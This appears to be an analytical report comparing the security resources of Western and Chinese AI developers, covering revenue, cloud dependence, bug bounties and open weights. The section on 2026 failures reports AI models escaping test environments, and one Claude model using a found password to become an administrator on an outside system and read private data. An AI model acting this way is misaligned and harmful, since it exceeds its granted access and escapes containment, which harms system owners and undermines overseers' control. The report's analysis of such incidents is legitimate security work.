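OpenAI raised its highest reward for reporting a security flaw from US$20,000 to US$100,000 in March 2025. Tencent's highest standard reward plus its minimum bonus comes to about US$6,400, although few researchers anywhere earn the maximum. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had read messages on OpenAI's internal staff forum in early 2023 without reaching the systems where the company builds its models. The public didn't learn of the break-in for more than a year, so a developer with no reported break-ins may still have had one. OpenAI isn't fully independent either, since Microsoft held about 27% of it after a restructuring in October 2025.

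xAI had a failure almost as basic as DeepSeek's while it was still independent. In spring 2025 an employee accidentally published a key to the company's private models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key still worked nearly two months after the security firm GitGuardian had warned the employee. Some of the models it opened were for SpaceX and Tesla. xAI now belongs to SpaceX and may be able to use its parent's security staff, so it is no longer a clean case of an independent developer.

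Anthropic has described its protection of model weights in more detail than Tencent or Alibaba. In May 2025 it announced stricter protections with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This limit gives defenders time. At a hypothetical 100 megabits per second, a thief would need about 22 hours to copy a one-terabyte model. A later Anthropic risk report has a section on model-weight security and notable controls.

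### Failures in both groups during 2026

In the summer of 2026 it emerged that AI models had broken out of the closed environments where their developers were testing them, and that some had hacked into real systems. The developers included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). A developer that can't keep its own model inside a test environment has a security problem even if no outsider is attacking it. On this evidence, large companies such as Google and Meta had this problem as well as independent developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

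Anthropic has published the most about its own part in this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. Anthropic called the incidents partly "a failure of operational security" and partly a problem with the models' behaviour.

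Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports further details from Anthropic's share prospectus. Four models reached outside systems, in unauthorised sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password and used it to become an administrator on someone else's system, where it could change settings and read a person's private data. Anthropic had told its partner to block internet access, but evidently neither company had a check that caught the mistake quickly. By comparison, Tencent's target for containing a break-in is 30 minutes.

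These incidents provide little evidence about whether an intruder could steal Claude's weights, because the mistake was in a partner's test environment, not in the systems that store the model. They are more like MiniMax's problems with suppliers and contractors. Anthropic had the failure despite its money, though the money probably helped it respond. It suspended some tests, paused the training environments it considered riskiest, and planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

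MiniMax's link scanner appears to have conflicted with its promise not to keep customers' data. Anthropic faced a similar conflict, since keeping no data makes misuse harder to spot. In September it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Designing such a system takes specialists who understand both the privacy promise and the monitoring. A startup could hire them, but they would be a much larger share of its staff than of Anthropic's.

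Western bug-reporting programmes need the same caution as Chinese ones, because some reward people for making a model misbehave. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a bounty for jailbreaks. The company aimed to build an internal method that could find as many jailbreaks as all the bounty's participants combined, at least against the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It finished this work in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. The testing is impressive, but it doesn't involve anyone trying to reach the model's weights.

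Outside ratings don't favour the large companies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic and OpenAI, both independent, above Google DeepMind and Meta in both of its 2025 editions. It ranked xAI, the third independent, much lower than the other two, and didn't rate Microsoft. As with the Chinese grades, these rankings are weak evidence about security resources.

### What the difference in revenue can pay for

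*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was US$16,956m in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 291 times MiniMax's quarterly average of US$58.3m, based on its revenue of US$116.6m for the first half of the year. Anthropic was growing fast and its figure is from a later period, so using the same six months for both companies cuts the ratio by about half.

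| Developer and period | Revenue (US$m) | Average per quarter (US$m) | Multiple of MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | 116.6 | 58.3 | 1 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16,286 | 8,143 | 140 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 16,956 | 16,956 | 291 |

If Anthropic and MiniMax each spent 1% of revenue on security staff, Anthropic would have about US$170m a quarter, enough for roughly 1,360 specialists at US$500,000 a year each. MiniMax would have about US$0.58m a quarter, enough for fewer than ten at its average pay of US$243,000 a year. The 1% share and the American salary are hypothetical, but the gap would still be large with other plausible numbers.

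A ten-person security team can handle the basics, such as sharing a monitoring rota, closing old accounts, scanning for open databases and answering outside researchers. It can't also run a permanent attack team, design special hardware protections and investigate suspected insiders. Anthropic could fund all of this without a parent company. Wealth matters more to a company's security than who owns it, so the Western independents are a poor guide to the Chinese ones.

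Most of Anthropic's revenue goes on computing and staff, and it made an operating loss of US$567m in the third quarter. But it has far more of its investors' money to draw on. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at US$131bn, about 100 times what MiniMax held in June. The company's stock-market debut in November then brought proceeds of US$81bn (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

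Cash also lets a company delay work to improve security. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, by more than a month to strengthen its defences against weight theft. It also warned investors that safety measures may slow it relative to competitors and affect revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

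On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes him as saying the delay was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". This may be the delay mentioned in the prospectus, which didn't name the model or give dates. Ortutay reports that no specific security incident prompted the delay.

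Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic had also held back some releases, but Amodei said that was because the software for detecting misuse wasn't good enough. Only the delay in pretraining is good evidence of resources going to weight security, though alignment was a second purpose of that delay.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects, including alignment. That figure isn't a count of security staff, but 100 people would be about 18% of MiniMax's workforce and 10% of Zhipu's. A six-week wait would also be harder on MiniMax, which has been releasing a language model roughly every ten weeks.

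Ownership may make such a delay easier at Anthropic than at most listed companies. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a company the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors can't easily overrule a delay. Mowshowitz is more sceptical and reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic won't slow down much unless the rest of the industry does. Amodei has likewise suggested that the company won't stand still while competitors pass it. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic can wait six weeks for security, but it may not show that the company would wait six months.

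### Renting from the same companies they compete with

Despite its wealth, Anthropic still depends on other companies' data centres. In early November, it had committed to spend about US$121.3bn on Google's cloud, out of US$895.4bn in total commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Google also invests in Anthropic and competes with it through its Gemini models. Alibaba is likewise a cloud supplier, investor and competitor to MiniMax. The proposed limits on MiniMax's Alibaba Cloud spending for 2026 to 2028 total US$1.2bn, about a hundredth of Anthropic's commitment to Google, although the contracts may cover different lengths of time.

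The size of a developer's contract probably affects its security more than the fact that it rents. A customer worth US$121bn can ask for separate buildings, its own encryption hardware and the right to send in inspectors, and the provider has a strong incentive to agree. MiniMax can ask Alibaba for the same terms, but Alibaba can more easily refuse and offer its standard service. The financial disclosures don't show whether Anthropic has obtained any such terms from Google, so this advantage is inferred from its bargaining power.

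Rapid growth creates some of the same problems for both. Anthropic spent US$5.0bn on computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, nearly 30% of its revenue. If some of that capacity came from new providers, security staff had to check unfamiliar systems quickly, before secret model weights were stored on them. A company with hundreds of security engineers can send a few to each new site, but it has more sites to check than a startup does, and a thief could steal the weights through a single weak site.

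OpenAI similarly depends on Microsoft and other providers for computing power, while Google and Microsoft can train models on machines they run themselves. The large companies therefore have to trust fewer outsiders with their models, which is an advantage regardless of how many security staff they employ. However, this didn't prevent a Google employee from using a notes app to copy confidential information.

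### Public commitments

Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which include a promise to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. By the end of 2025, all six had also published a safety framework. Of the eight Chinese developers, only Zhipu signed, and it missed its deadline for publishing a framework. Public commitments therefore differ considerably between Western and Chinese developers, but hardly at all between large companies and independents.

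A framework that states which attackers a company's defences should stop gives outsiders a starting point for judging whether the company has spent enough on security. Anthropic's stricter protections, for example, aim to stop criminal groups and most insiders from stealing model weights, but not the most capable state attackers. There is no comparable public statement for Tencent's Hunyuan or Moonshot's Kimi.

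Companies can fall far short of the targets they publish, and they usually judge for themselves whether they have met them. Johnson reports that Anthropic has begun giving METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If these outside evaluators are also allowed to examine security and publish what they find, their reports could become better evidence than any filing. But an intruder could steal the evaluators' accounts, so Anthropic has to protect them as carefully as its employees'.

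### How open weights change the task

Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep those of their strongest models secret. Some Western developers have released weights too, including Meta for many Llama models and OpenAI for two models in August 2025. Whether a developer releases its weights affects how much protection it needs, and therefore how to judge a small security team.

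A developer that plans to publish its model's weights has to keep them secret only until release, so the same monthly risk of theft is less serious for it than for a closed developer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes worth stealing in its last month of training, is tested for a month and then stays on sale for a year. A closed developer has to guard it for 14 months and an open one for two. If the chance of theft were 1% a month, the closed developer would have about a 13% chance of losing the secret and the open one about 2%.

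The developer of an open model also has fewer places to guard. A closed model's weights sit on every machine that answers customers, often in several companies' data centres, and a thief could target any of those machines. The machines that serve an open model hold weights that anyone can download, so the developer can concentrate its defences on the training cluster and the storage for unfinished models. Zhipu might therefore reasonably spend much less than Anthropic on protecting weights, even relative to revenue.

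Closed developers also have to watch their customers for distillation, which guarding the weights can't prevent because rivals need only the model's answers. Anthropic has called for an end to "industrial-scale distillation", but says it does not want a ban on open-weight models as a category. Once a developer has released its weights, it has little reason to watch for distillation, because anyone can run the model on their own machine and collect its answers.

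Publishing a model's weights doesn't make user data less sensitive. DeepSeek's exposed chats were just as private even though anyone could download R1, and leaked passwords harm a programmer just as much when the coding assistant that leaked them has public weights. Open developers may have relatively more to lose from such leaks, because customers can leave a careless developer and run the same model with another provider.

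Unreleased models and private training code need full protection in either case. A thief who copied a Chinese developer's next model a month before its release could offer it first. A small team with only one cluster to guard might protect this work well, but a company that thinks of itself as open may be slow to notice that some of its files are still secret.

### Which parts of the Western gap are documented

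The prediction about specialised teams has the best Western support of those that follow from a resource gap. Google's Project Zero and Microsoft's security workforce, the equivalent of 34,000 engineers, are publicly known and far exceed anything xAI had as an independent company. Judging by the size of their businesses, Google, Microsoft and Meta very likely each employ more security staff than OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of those people protect email, phones, advertising systems and other products that the independent AI companies don't have.

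It is unknown how many of these security staff work on AI. Google could have 50 or 500 people protecting Gemini's weights, and Anthropic could have more than Google in either case. Staffing depends on decisions inside each company, and revenue no longer shows which has more now that Anthropic earns US$17bn in a quarter. The Western gap in protection of the models themselves could have closed or even reversed.

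The prediction that large companies have fewer basic failures has little support. xAI's exposed key fits it, but Microsoft's preventable intrusion, Meta's leaked weights and Google's stolen files count against it, and the test escapes of 2026 involved both groups. Large companies have many more systems that can fail, so these cases don't prove that they are worse for their size. The prediction that they respond faster is untested because no one has published comparable repair times for the six companies.

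xAI could eventually provide a useful test because the same developer has now been in both groups. Researchers could compare how long it took to cancel exposed keys before February 2026 with how long it takes under SpaceX. A clear improvement would suggest that a parent company's security staff do reach its AI developers, though xAI's own growth could explain some of it.
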